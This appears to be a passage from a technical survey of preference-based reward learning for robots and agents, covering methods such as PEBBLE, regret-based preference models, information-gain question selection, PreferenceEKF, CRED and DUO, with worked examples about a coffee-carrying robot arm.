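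A PEBBLE agent begins by exploring without a teacher. It receives a reward for reaching unfamiliar states, equal to the logarithm of the distance between the current state and one of its nearest neighbours among the states already visited. After 10,000 steps, the agent has produced varied movements for a teacher to compare.

The agent also stores all its experience and learns from it repeatedly. Whenever the reward model changes, the program relabels every stored step with a recalculated reward. Suppose an early model gave the coffee arm a reward of 0.8 for a fast swing past the laptop, and the teacher's later answers bring the prediction down to −0.3. The stored 0.8 would keep raising the Q-value of that swing, so the program replaces it with −0.3, and the arm learns from the old recording to avoid the swing.

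Lee and colleagues ran their main tests with a scripted teacher. On three simulated walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 answers performed as well as the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward. Their updated version of the 2017 method did not perform as well as its own learning algorithm trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 answers. Exploring first also helped the 2017 method on two of these tasks, so part of the gain does not depend on the rest of PEBBLE.

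PEBBLE also matched training on the true reward in six Meta-World tasks, in which a simulated robot arm does jobs such as opening a drawer. But it was allowed 2,500 to 50,000 answers per task. At the contractors' pace of 3 to 5 seconds per answer, a person would need 42 to 69 hours to give 50,000 answers.

With the researchers as teachers, the one-legged robot learned a backflip from 50 answers, compared with 900 in 2017. Neither paper measured how good the flips were, so the ratio is only a rough guide to the improvement. In another test, a two-legged walker had earned the maximum score under a hand-written reward while using only one leg. It walked on both legs after 200 human answers.

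### What does a preference express?

The reward models described so far all assume that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards, its partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also judge how good the decisions were. In one of their examples, the first clip ends with a car speeding towards a brick wall it hasn't yet hit. In the other, a car escapes an imminent crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because it contains no damage, yet most people would presumably prefer the second.

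They propose regret as the basis for preferences. The regret of a clip is the total amount by which its actions fall short of the best ones available:

regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

Here V*(s) is the total future reward that an optimal policy collects from state s, and Q*(s, a) is the total from taking action a in s and acting optimally afterwards. The probability of preferring a clip has the Bradley–Terry form, with the clip's negative regret in place of its total reward. Each term in the regret is an advantage with its sign reversed. COACH also uses advantages, but measures them relative to the agent's current behaviour rather than the best possible behaviour.

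Suppose the coffee arm loses 1 point per step until it delivers the cup, and it starts five steps from the goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model gives each a 50 percent chance of being preferred. The first clip has no regret. The second ends seven steps from the goal, so the best possible total drops from −5 to −2 − 7 = −9, a regret of 4. The regret model therefore gives the first clip a 98 percent chance of being preferred.

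Knox and colleagues tested the two models by teaching people a delivery game on a grid, including the reward for each event, and collecting 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. The regret model better predicted answers held back from fitting, with a cross-entropy loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses mean that the regret model typically gave the person's actual answer a probability of about 57 percent, and the partial return model about 54 percent. Both models leave most of the variation in people's answers unexplained.

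The choice of model also affected the learned policies. With small sets of human answers, the regret model led to near-optimal behaviour more often than the partial-return model did, but with large sets both always led to it. Before these tests, the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to help the partial-return model, which had done worse than a random policy without them.

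Part of that model's problem is mathematical. If the reward model adds 2 points to every step, the totals of two equally long clips rise by the same amount and the predicted preference doesn't change. But in the delivery example, the addition turns a penalty of 1 point per step into a reward of 1 point, and the arm does best by never delivering the cup. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited preferences based on regret always contain enough information to recover the optimal behaviour, while preferences based on partial return sometimes do not. Researchers can avoid this particular problem by giving every episode the same length. Christiano and colleagues did this in their 2017 experiments, but their aim was to keep the end of an episode from revealing information about the task.

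*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, a 2023 follow-up, studies the case where people's answers follow regret but the algorithm assumes they follow partial return.

The two formulas have the same form, so the algorithm learns each action's advantage and, according to the 2023 paper, wrongly uses it as reward. This does little harm if the learned values are exact, because the best actions get a reward of 0 and all others get a negative reward. But comparisons don't determine the zero point. If the model sets it slightly too high, every good step gets a small positive reward, and the agent can collect more by delaying the end of the task.

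People's answers also depend on what the researchers ask. The contractors in 2017 had instructions to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only what they saw, which is close to a definition of partial return. Their answers therefore provide little evidence of how people judge clips without such guidance.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this effect directly in the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers significantly towards partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making moved them slightly towards regret, but the shift was not significant, with nine people in each group.

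The researchers also taught groups of ten people to calculate either partial return or regret. Both groups followed their assigned model significantly more closely than untrained people did. But reward models that learned from the partial-return group's answers performed comparatively poorly, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to the same mathematical weakness. When people moved to a new game after the lessons, only the partial-return training still significantly affected their answers. In that game, untrained people's answers already fitted the regret model better than trained people's answers fitted the partial-return model.

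The regret model requires people to recognise the best action, or come close. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) object in *SP3O* that people may not know it. They suggest that people add up the reward in a clip and then estimate how well the agent they are watching would do from where the clip ends. This also explains why people prefer an arm that is approaching the goal. The delivery game is partial evidence against the objection. Knox and colleagues designed it so that the best action would be hard to work out from most positions, and regret still predicted people's answers better. Assmus and colleagues used only simulated preferences, so they did not test whether their model predicts people's preferences any better.

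Another option is to compare whole trajectories, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) does. If two trajectories start and end in the same states and chance plays no part, all these models give the same answer. However, when trajectories are long, it is harder to tell which steps were responsible for the judgement.

### Methods from 2026

PEBBLE explores before it has a reward model and then mostly pursues the predicted reward. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, have the agent keep exploring wherever its predictions are uncertain. It learns ensembles of three kinds of model, which predict the reward, the next state and the long-run value. Before each move, it simulates many possible sequences of actions and scores each one by

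Σ γᵗ (reward + λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂) + γᴴ (value + λ₃u₃)

The sum runs over the H steps of the plan, and the last term covers what comes after the plan ends. The terms u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the uncertainties in the reward, the next state and the value, and mostly reflect how much the models in each ensemble disagree. The weights λ adjust automatically. The agent takes the first action of the best plan, then plans again.

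Suppose the coffee arm has a familiar route with a predicted score of 5 and uncertainty bonuses of 0.3, and an untried one with a predicted score of 4.5 and bonuses of 1.2. It takes the untried route, because that route's total of 5.7 is higher than the familiar route's 5.3, and the teacher can then compare clips of it. Once the budget of questions runs out, the agent stops planning and follows a policy it has learned by then.

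Nabail and colleagues tested UBP2 on ten Meta-World tasks with simulated answers. Success averaged 76.1 percent over the whole of training, a measure that favours agents that learn early. RUNE, which adds a bonus for reward uncertainty but does not plan, reached 60.8 percent, and MRN, another method without planning, reached 61.6. UBP2 had the highest average on nine of the ten tasks. The researchers tuned its planning horizon separately for each task, which probably helped. They also removed its parts one at a time:

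| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full UBP2 | 76.1% |
| Without the reward-uncertainty bonus | 75.5% |
| Without the value-uncertainty bonus | 74.3% |
| Without the next-state bonus | 69.8% |
| Without its method of choosing questions | 69.3% |
| Without any of the four | 62.6% |

Removing the reward bonus barely changed the average. UBP2 uses uncertainty about the reward to choose both questions and actions, but it seems to matter more for choosing questions. These comparisons used only five runs per task, so the smaller gaps are unreliable.

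SP3O uses no reward model. It collects many answers about the same pair of clips and uses the Bradley–Terry formula to calculate the difference in total reward from the share of answers favouring each clip. If 73 percent favour the first clip, its total reward must be about 1 higher. The algorithm then changes the policy directly, making the actions in the better clip more likely. On three simulated robots, SP3O with the best of three clip lengths beat other methods without reward models at the longest task length.

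But SP3O keeps needing new answers, whereas a reward model trained on old answers can score new behaviour. Assmus and colleagues simulated 50 answers for every pair. For a task of 1,000 steps and clips of 50 steps, their set-up would require about 4.5 million answers over 100 policy updates.

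## How does an agent choose which comparison to ask about?

A person's choice between two trajectories gives the agent at most one bit of information, so the agent should choose the pair carefully. If a robot arm carrying coffee has already learned to avoid the laptop, asking whether it should gives it no new information. To find a more useful question, the agent needs to track its uncertainty about the reward and have a rule for scoring each possible question based on that uncertainty.

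### A belief over rewards

The simplest version uses a linear reward, like the weighted sum of four features in the coffee task:

R(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ)

Here Φ(ξ) lists the features of a trajectory ξ, and w lists their unknown weights. The agent keeps a belief, a probability distribution over all possible values of w. After each answer it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

P(w | answer) ∝ P(answer | w) P(w)

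The Bradley–Terry model gives P(answer | w). Suppose two weightings are equally likely, and the person would choose the first path with probability 0.9 under one and 0.3 under the other. If the person chooses the first path, the probabilities of the two weightings become 0.75 and 0.25.

After a few answers, the belief has no simple formula, so the program represents it by samples, for instance 100 weight vectors drawn so that more likely ones appear more often. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm can produce these samples by making random changes to a weight vector. It always keeps a change that makes the vector fit the answers better, and sometimes keeps one that makes the fit worse.

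Finding the best series of questions is computationally intractable in general, so in the methods below the agent chooses only the best next question, updates its belief, and chooses again.

### Volume removal

Sadigh and colleagues' 2017 method scores a question by how much probability the answer is expected to eliminate. Before rescaling, a weighting w keeps a fraction P(answer | w) of its probability and loses the rest. The score is the average loss over all weightings and answers. If p₁ and p₂ are the overall probabilities of the two answers, averaged over the belief, this works out as

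volume removal = 1 − (p₁² + p₂²)

The rule has a serious flaw, which Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, in *Asking Easy Questions*, pointed out in 2019. Because p₁ and p₂ add up to 1,

p₁² + p₂² = ½ + 2(p₁ − ½)²

This is never less than ½, so the score is never more than ½. If the two clips are identical, the person picks each with probability ½ whatever the weights are. The question therefore gets the highest possible score, even though the agent cannot learn anything from the answer.

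Volume removal had nevertheless worked well in earlier experiments. Bıyık and colleagues explain that the search for the best pair usually gets stuck before reaching the true maximum, at pairs that are often informative.

Pairs that are almost identical also cause problems. In one example, a household robot is learning how fast to move and treats every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely. It can split this range in half by asking someone to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. An accurate answer would rule out half the range, but nobody can see the difference between the two speeds.

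### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume removal with information gain, which is based on entropy. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over the possible outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, eight equally likely outcomes have 3 bits, and an outcome that is already certain has 0. Information gain is the expected fall in the entropy of the belief over w when the agent hears the answer. An equivalent form is easier to compute and to interpret:

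information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the person's own uncertainty, which is how close to 50/50 the choice would be for someone with weights w. A good question has an answer that the robot cannot predict but the person can give with confidence.

Suppose the coffee arm has two equally likely hypotheses, that the person cares most about the laptop or about their own distance from the cup. The table compares three questions the arm could ask.

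| | Two nearly identical paths | One path near the laptop, one near the person | A clean delivery and a spill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing the first path if the laptop matters most | 50% | 5% | 95% |
| Chance of choosing it if the person's distance matters most | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| Volume removal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.095 |
| Robot's uncertainty about the answer | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.29 bits |
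| Person's own uncertainty | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.29 bits |
| Information gain | 0 bits | 0.71 bits | 0 bits |

Volume removal gives the first two questions the same score because it depends only on the averaged prediction, which is 50/50 for both. Information gain scores them differently. It also gives the third question a low score because that question, though easy, has the same likely answer under both hypotheses.

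With M samples of the weights, the program estimates the information gain of a question as

(1/M) Σ P(answer | w) log₂ [ M P(answer | w) / Σ P(answer | w′) ]

where the outer sum runs over every answer and every sample w, and the inner sum over every sample w′. This takes about as much computation as volume removal. Choosing one question at a time also carries a guarantee. If the agent picks from a finite set of questions and sampling errors are negligible, asking about three times as many questions as the best possible series gathers at least 95 percent as much information.

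### Testing the two rules

Bıyık and colleagues compared the rules on four simulated tasks: an abstract linear system, a car driving near another vehicle (Driver), a robot tossing an object into baskets (Tosser), and a Fetch robot reaching past obstacles. For each task they simulated 100 users with random weights, whose choices followed the Bradley–Terry model and were therefore sometimes wrong. Information gain brought the learned weights close to the true ones faster on all four tasks.

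They also tried giving users a third answer, "about equal". The model for this has a parameter δ, the smallest difference a person can perceive. The chance of choosing the first trajectory becomes

P(first) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ + R₂ − R₁))

and "about equal" takes up whatever probability the two choices leave. With δ = 1, a person facing two equally good paths says "about equal" 46 percent of the time. If one path is better by 3 points, this falls to 10 percent.

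The table gives the average number of wrong answers per simulated user, with the number of "about equal" answers in brackets.

| Task | Information gain | Volume removal | Information gain with "about equal" | Volume removal with "about equal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2.8 | 6.0 | 1.1 (6.3) | 2.8 (11.4) |
| Driver | 3.5 | 5.3 | 1.7 (9.0) | 2.2 (11.0) |
| Tosser | 3.3 | 5.6 | 1.3 (8.8) | 2.0 (10.7) |
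| Fetch | 3.5 | 5.1 | 1.6 (9.1) | 2.1 (11.3) |

Information gain led to fewer wrong answers in every row, with the largest difference among the early questions. Some of the improvement from adding "about equal" as a third answer is automatic, since a user who gives that answer can't choose the worse path. But the option also helped the robot learn faster under both rules. It partly fixes the flaw in volume removal, because two identical clips no longer produce evenly spread answers and so no longer get the top score. The option still helped in another simulation where the robot had to estimate each user's δ.

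In the user study, 15 people answered questions about Driver and Tosser, and 12 answered questions about a real Fetch robot. For each task, each person answered 15 questions chosen by each rule, in random order and without the "about equal" option. They rated the information gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). They more often said they couldn't tell the two options apart with volume removal, and this difference was significant in Driver and Tosser. In those two tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned through information gain (p < 0.05).

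The search method put volume removal at a disadvantage. The program scored 500,000 ready-made pairs and chose the highest-scoring one, whereas volume removal had succeeded earlier because the searches missed the true maximum. A scoring rule that gets worse with a more thorough search is a poor one, but the thorough search may explain why the gap was so wide.

### When to stop asking

Answering a question also takes the person's time and attention, so Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's expected information gain and stop when even the best remaining question scores below zero. If the penalty is 0.1 bits for every question, the robot stops once every remaining question is expected to provide less than 0.1 bits of information. The penalty can also vary between questions. In their simulations, it was lower when the two trajectories differed mainly in one feature, which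 should make them easier to interpret. After the researchers tuned the penalty on one set of simulated users, the rule stopped close to the best time for another set.

The paper's proof that stopping at this point is optimal treats the later questions as fixed in advance, while the robot chooses each one after hearing the previous answer. A question expected to yield slightly too little information to justify the person's time can still be worth asking if its answer shows which question to ask next, so the rule may stop too early. Someone also has to decide how many bits of information justify a minute of a person's time.

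### Neural reward models

A neural network has thousands of parameters or more, and sampling from a probability distribution over all of them takes a lot of computation. Instead, the agent usually uses an ensemble of networks, as in the 2017 training loop, and asks about the pair for which the networks' predictions vary most.

Ensemble disagreement avoids volume removal's flaw, because every network gives two identical clips a 50 percent chance each, so the networks agree. But disagreement doesn't always rank questions as information gain does. Suppose two networks put the chance that a person prefers the first clip at 30 and 70 percent for one pair, and at 1 and 37 percent for another. The first pair has the higher variance, 0.040 against 0.032, but asking about it yields only 0.12 bits on average. Asking about the second yields 0.19, because one of the possible answers would almost rule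 out a network.

Five networks are also a very small sample of the possible reward models, and adding more means training more. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, keep a proper belief but restrict it to a few directions in which the network can change. Their method, PreferenceEKF, works as follows:

1. The program trains one network on eight labelled pairs and saves 200 snapshots of its parameters along the way.
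2. It finds the 200 main directions in which the parameters moved. From then on, 200 numbers describe any version of the network, as distances along these directions from the last snapshot.
3. It keeps a Gaussian (bell-shaped) belief over the 200 numbers, draws 100 versions of the network from it, and uses them to find the pair with the highest information gain.
4. After the person answers, an extended Kalman filter updates the belief.

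The network had more than 4,000 parameters, so a Gaussian belief over all of them would need a table of over 16 million entries to record how they vary together. Restricting the belief to 200 numbers reduces the table to 40,000 entries.

Engineers commonly use Kalman filters to track moving objects from noisy measurements. Here the "measurement" is the person's answer, recorded as y = 1 for the first clip and 0 for the second, and ŷ is the predicted probability of choosing the first:

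new estimate = old estimate + K (y − ŷ)

The gain K is large when the belief is uncertain and small when answers are noisy. Suppose the belief about a single number has a variance of 0.07 and the answer noise is also 0.07, as in the paper, and ŷ rises one for one with that number. Then K is 0.5. If the predicted chance of the person choosing the first clip was 60 percent and they chose it, the estimate rises by 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2 and the variance halves to 0.035. The filter needs only the next answer to update again, whereas an ensemble normally retrains on all the answers.

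Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF on 12 simulated tasks, including walking, finding a way through a maze and twirling a pen with a robot hand. Simulated teachers answered 60 questions per task and got about 5 to 15 percent of them wrong. Over the course of learning, PreferenceEKF predicted held-out answers significantly better than an ensemble and two other methods. Its lead over a fourth method, which samples only the network's last layer, was not significant (p = 0.064), but that method took 780 minutes and PreferenceEKF took 12. PreferenceEKF was also about five times as fast as the ensemble.

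Most of this success comes from how the method represents uncertainty, since PreferenceEKF did not do significantly better when it chose questions by information gain than when it chose them at random. Despite its better predictions, agents trained on the reward models from all the methods performed about equally well. A Gaussian belief also has a single peak, which suits learning from one teacher. When Zhou and Biyik used answers from a crowd of people, whose tastes presumably differed, none of the methods predicted the answers well.

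### Several questions at once

A person may have to wait while the agent updates its belief and searches for the next pair. The agent can instead choose a batch of questions and collect all the answers before updating. But the ten highest-scoring pairs may be versions of the same question. In the coffee example, asking the second question in the table once yields 0.71 bits, and asking it again adds only 0.17.

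A batch of questions therefore needs variety as well as high scores. The program can shortlist informative comparisons, then repeatedly find the two most similar and drop the less informative one until the batch is small enough. Bıyık and colleagues note that batch methods developed for volume removal work equally well with information gain, because they require only a belief and a score for each question.

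El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences*, score each pair on both uncertainty and variety. They train a single model, so they cannot measure disagreement across an ensemble and instead measure uncertainty by how close the model's prediction is to 50 percent. On its own, this measure favours near-identical pairs, as volume removal does, so they multiply it by the sum of two distances, one between the pair's two trajectories and the other between the pair and the most similar pair already answered.

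In their test, a controller had to bring three masses connected by springs to rest, and a script labeled whichever trajectory settled sooner as the preferred one. A controller trained on 20 random pairs and 20 chosen pairs took 8.5 time steps to settle on average, compared with 8.9 for one trained on 300 pairs. However, after each question the researchers trained two versions of the controller and kept the one that settled faster in further simulations. As they acknowledge, a real user would have to make that choice too, so the method uses more feedback than the 40 comparisons.

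The method allows batches, but in the experiment the agent chose one pair at a time. With larger batches, the score would not prevent duplicates within a batch, because it measures a pair's distance only from pairs that already have an answer.

### Designing a situation to ask about

The questions so far all come from a fixed environment. If the laptop is in a far corner of the table, no sensible path goes near it, so no comparison can reveal how much the person cares about it. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lets the robot rearrange the table in simulation before it asks.

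CRED searches at two levels. The inner search takes one arrangement, draws weightings from the belief, and keeps a set that differ strongly from each other. It then plans the best trajectory under each weighting and computes the information gain of every pair of trajectories. The outer search looks for the arrangement whose best pair has the highest information gain. Testing an arrangement takes a lot of planning, so CRED fits a statistical model to the results so far. The model predicts the information gain of untried arrangements and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. CRED next tests an arrangement whose predicted gain is high or very uncertain.

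In one of the three test tasks, which is much like the coffee example, a robot carries a cup across a table with fruit, a laptop, a phone and other objects, which the program can move. In the second task the program changes the road surfaces on a delivery robot's route, and in the third it changes the wind around a simulated moon lander. With ten simulated users per task, the correlation between learned and true rewards reached 0.979 on the table, 0.906 on the roads and 0.998 for the lander. Removing either level of the search made learning slower or less accurate.

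Tung and colleagues then asked 25 people six questions per method in the table and road tasks. One comparison method always used the best trajectory under the robot's average belief, with some random variation. The other chose between random trajectories in randomly changed environments.

| | CRED | Random trajectories and environments | Average belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median correlation with the true reward, table | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
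| Median correlation with the true reward, roads | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Median ease of choosing, out of 7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

All of CRED's advantages listed in the table were significant except its lead over random environments in the table task. The researchers set the "true reward" by telling participants to keep the cup away from electronics and the delivery robot off asphalt. This made accuracy measurable, but it means the study tested how well people can convey a preference they were given and didn't test how well CRED learns their own preferences. The two-level search is also slow and needs a simulator that can show the altered scene convincingly.

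### Learning only what changes behaviour

Information gain about the weights counts every bit equally, including bits that make no difference to what the robot does. Suppose the coffee arm has four equally likely weightings. The first three all make the detour around the laptop the best path, and only the fourth makes it better to pass over. The arm can ask one of two questions, and the person always answers correctly:

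- Question A separates the first two weightings from the last two. It yields 1 bit about the weights, but only 0.31 bits about which path is best.
- Question B separates the first three from the fourth. It yields 0.81 bits about the weights, and all of them are about which path is best.

An agent using ordinary information gain would choose A, although one answer to B would settle the matter. With a rule based on behaviour, it would choose B. Tung and colleagues mention one such rule, published by Wilde, Kulić and Smith in 2020, which selects questions by regret. The agent uses it to find cases in which acting on the wrong weighting would lead to much worse results.

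The objection is that behaviour depends on the situation. The first three weightings agree on this table, but they might disagree once someone moves the laptop into the middle of the detour. An arm that had learned only which path was best would then have to ask again. CRED takes an intermediate position. It compares only trajectories that are best under some plausible weighting, so it doesn't ask about weightings that lead to the same path. But it also searches for arrangements in which those weightings would lead to different paths. Whether the search is worthwhile depends on how much the robot's surroundings will change.

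An agent can also avoid asking about weights that other feedback has already settled. In the method of Merker and colleagues, the robot remains uncertain only about the weights of features that the teacher's demonstrations neglected, so maximizing information gain is enough to make it choose pairs that differ in those features.

According to *Improving through Interaction* (2026), choosing questions purely by information gain may lead the person to conclude that the robot is not learning. The rule favours trajectories with equal reward under the robot's current estimate, and near the end of learning these tend to have a reward close to zero. The behaviour on screen therefore stays mediocre even as the robot's estimate keeps improving. The paper's own method chooses informative questions whose trajectories also get visibly better over time.

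### Questions a person can answer reliably

Information gain favours easy questions only if the agent has a realistic model of what people find easy. In the usual choice model, a person is most certain when the options' rewards are furthest apart. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* that people also struggle to compare options so different that they have little common ground.

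They represent the person's ideal and the options as points in a space, and assume that people prefer the nearer option. The probability of choosing option p over option q is

P(p preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)), with f = (d_q − d_p) / (σ₀ √(d_q² + d_p²))

where d_p and d_q are the squared distances from the ideal to each option and σ₀ sets the amount of noise. Dividing by the distances makes judgements of remote options less reliable. Suppose the person's ideal is one unit above the agent's estimate, the two options lie at equal distances on either side of the estimate, and σ₀ is 0.5. If the options are 0.1 units from the estimate, the person chooses the better one 63 percent of the time. At 1 unit this rises to 88 percent, and at 10 units it is back to 63.

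Nadagouda and colleagues use this model to construct a question directly, without scoring thousands of candidates. Their method, Info-Synth, places the midpoint between the options at the agent's current estimate, which makes both answers equally likely. The options differ along the direction in which the belief is most uncertain. A short numerical search sets the distance between them, which is roughly proportional to the agent's remaining uncertainty.

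For example, if the coffee arm's best guess for the distance from the laptop is 30 centimetres, give or take 10, it would ask the person to choose between about 20 and about 40. Once it is sure to within 3 centimetres, it would ask about roughly 27 and 33. If the agent can only use existing options, two further procedures find a pair of them close to the ideal one.

In simulations, Info-Synth located the user's ideal more accurately than an earlier method that also constructs its questions, although only slightly so when there was little noise. The earlier method was at a disadvantage because it assumed a different response model. Nadagouda and colleagues also used Info-Synth to tune three settings of a simulated wheeled robot so that it followed a path closely. Info-Synth produced the lowest tracking error in all four comparisons, but a script judged the paths by that same error and answered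 more consistently the more the two errors differed. The only human answers came from an existing collection of preferences between text summaries, used in an experiment on finding good questions faster. None of these experiments directly tested the assumption that sets Info-Synth apart, that people become less reliable when two robot behaviours are very different.

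## Do chosen questions beat random ones?

An agent that chooses its questions needs a belief about the reward or an ensemble of models, and it has to search through many candidates. Random questions need none of this, so selection is only worthwhile if it saves enough of the teacher's time. To test whether it does, researchers have to compare a selection rule with random questions, not just with another rule, as when they compare information gain with volume removal. Comparisons with random questions since 2017 have had mixed results.

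### Simulated robots and games

Christiano and colleagues tested the parts of their 2017 training loop one at a time. In one test, they used random pairs of clips instead of the pairs on which their reward models disagreed most. Scripted teachers gave 700 answers per robot task and 5,500 per Atari game. Choosing by disagreement made the agent worse on some tasks, and they called their rule a crude approximation. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, interpreted the same results as showing that choosing by disagreement helped on around three quarters of the tasks.

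*Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment* (Clarke, 2019), a master's dissertation at Oxford, tested seven possible explanations for the mixed result. Most experiments used CartPole, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. A script answered the questions without error, and Clarke counted how many answers the agent needed to solve the task.

Retraining the reward model from scratch after every round reduced the number of answers needed, but it did so for random questions too. Choosing questions one at a time worked better than choosing ten at once, probably because the ten highest-scoring pairs overlapped. With both changes in place, none of the four selection rules Clarke tried, including information gain, did significantly better than random questions over 20 runs.

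Clarke tested whether the ensemble's uncertainty estimates were wrong by filling half the pool of candidate pairs with copies of a single pair. Random selection kept picking the copies and did badly, while selection by information gain did about as well as before, so the estimates were at least good enough for it to avoid repeated questions.

Clarke's preferred explanation is that CartPole is so easy that the reward model was good enough before its uncertainty estimates became useful. The agent solved CartPole after about 30 answers, and in earlier image classification research, choosing examples by information gain had no clear advantage over choosing them at random before about the 50th example.

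On a harder task, however, both information gain and ensemble disagreement needed fewer answers than random selection, though Clarke ran each method only three times. The task was a 4 by 4 grid with one goal square and one square of lava. About 95 percent of the clips from an untrained agent showed neither square, so two clips drawn at random differed in reward only about 10 percent of the time, and most random questions were wasted. In the same grid without lava, where 17 percent of clips reached the goal, a single run showed no advantage.

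However, selection fails again if informative behaviour is too rare. Clarke's example is passing another car in Enduro. The program scores a pool of only ten times as many pairs as it needs. If one clip in 1,000 shows something informative, a pool of 100 pairs has only an 18 percent chance of containing such a clip, and no rule can pick a question that isn't in the pool.

### Imperfect teachers and better filters

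In 2021, Lee, Smith and colleagues, in *B-Pref*, introduced a benchmark for learning from preferences with six scripted teachers:

- Oracle always prefers the clip with more true reward.
- Stoc answers according to the Bradley–Terry model, so it makes most of its mistakes on close calls.
- Mistake gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time, however obvious the right one is.
- Skip refuses to answer when neither clip earns enough reward.
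- Equal calls two clips equal when their rewards are close.
- Myopic gives more weight to the end of a clip. A step ten steps before the end counts about a third as much as the last one.

The benchmark covers two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method did well with Equal and Skip but often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc. On the hardest walking task, a four-legged robot called Quadruped, both methods learned more from Equal and Skip than from the flawless Oracle.

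Lee and colleagues also used Quadruped to compare ways of choosing questions for PEBBLE, with budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 questions and ten runs each. Two uncertainty rules, which chose questions by ensemble disagreement or by how close the predicted answer was to 50/50, beat random selection. Choosing pairs to cover the range of behaviour as evenly as possible took longer and did not beat random selection. With the Equal teacher, the uncertainty rules received more "equal" answers than the other rules but still produced better walkers, so ties were evidently informative.

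This is good evidence for uncertainty rules on one task. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also concludes that these rules often seem to do better than random selection. But the gain varies between methods. Choosing questions clearly helped UBP2 but made no significant difference to PreferenceEKF.

A script also doesn't mind a long series of near-ties. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DUO*, argue that rules based on closeness to 50/50 burden people with questions that are inherently hard to answer. They identify two further sources of waste, which are questions about behaviour the agent has abandoned and near-duplicates within a batch. DUO filters the candidates in three stages:

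1. For each stored trajectory, the program adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the current policy gives to its actions. It ignores trajectories with a below-average total and samples the rest in proportion to how far they lie above the average. It then pairs random segments from this sample.
2. It drops every pair on which all the reward models favour the same segment, and ranks the others by the gap between the highest and lowest prediction.
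3. It groups the top pairs by how the predicted difference in reward develops from step to step, and asks about the pair nearest the centre of each group.

Suppose five models estimate the chance that a person prefers the first segment at 30, 45, 50, 60 and 70 percent. The gap between the highest and lowest estimates is 40 points. If all five estimates lie between 48 and 52 percent, the gap is at most 4 points, so DUO ranks that question much lower.

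Feng and colleagues report that DUO outperformed earlier methods on simulated walking and robot-arm tasks with the same number of questions, and that it was robust to imperfect scripted teachers. Each of the three filters contributed. The first filter also carries a risk. If an early reward model scores a good behaviour too low, the agent may abandon it, and that behaviour will then rarely appear in later questions.

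### Choosing which actions to label

Choosing questions can also reduce the number of labels needed in policy shaping. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) extends Advise to several teachers of unknown reliability. The agent asks them only about the actions it is least sure of, and it still learns from the environment's reward.

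The agent has to work out which teachers are reliable and which actions are best at the same time, although each of these depends on the other. It alternates between two calculations until the results settle:

1. Using its current beliefs about the best actions, it estimates how many of each teacher's labels were correct. If a teacher said "right" about an action that is best with probability 0.9, the agent counts 0.9 of a correct label and 0.1 of an incorrect one.
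2. Using the new estimates of each teacher's consistency C, it recalculates the probability that each action is best. It starts from the policy it has learned from reward and multiplies in the labels, as in Advise.

Labels from a teacher with an estimated C below 0.5 therefore count in reverse. The average estimate of C is

(r + 90) / (r + w + 100)

where r and w are the estimated numbers of correct and incorrect labels. The agent thus starts as if it had already seen 90 correct labels and 10 incorrect ones from every teacher. This is a generous assumption. A teacher whose true C is 0.3 must give about 200 labels before the estimate falls below 0.5, even if the agent judges every one of them accurately. Until then, the agent takes misleading labels at face value.

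In a Pac-Man test without active querying, estimating C, the probability that a teacher's feedback is correct, protected the agent against unreliable teachers, as it did in Yamagata and colleagues' simulations. But the best result came from an agent that assumed C was 0.8 from the start and had a teacher who was right 80% of the time.

To decide what to ask, the agent calculates the probability p that each action it took in the latest episode was the best one available. As in Advise, p combines the labels with the agent's own experience. Here each Q-value is a bell curve that narrows as the agent tries the action more often.

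Ordinary entropy would then give misleading scores. For a yes-or-no question such as "is this action the best?", it peaks at p = 0.5. But an agent that knows nothing about four actions gives each a probability of 0.25, and its entropy should be highest there. Erskine and colleagues therefore rescale p before taking the entropy:

p′ = p / (p + (1 − p) / (N − 1))

Here N is the number of actions. The formula compares the action with its average rival instead of with all its rivals together, and the entropy of p′ is the one-vs-all entropy. With four actions it gives these values:

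| Probability that the action is best | Ordinary entropy | One-vs-all entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.14 bits | 0.32 bits |
| 0.25 | 0.81 bits | 1 bit |
| 0.50 | 1 bit | 0.81 bits |
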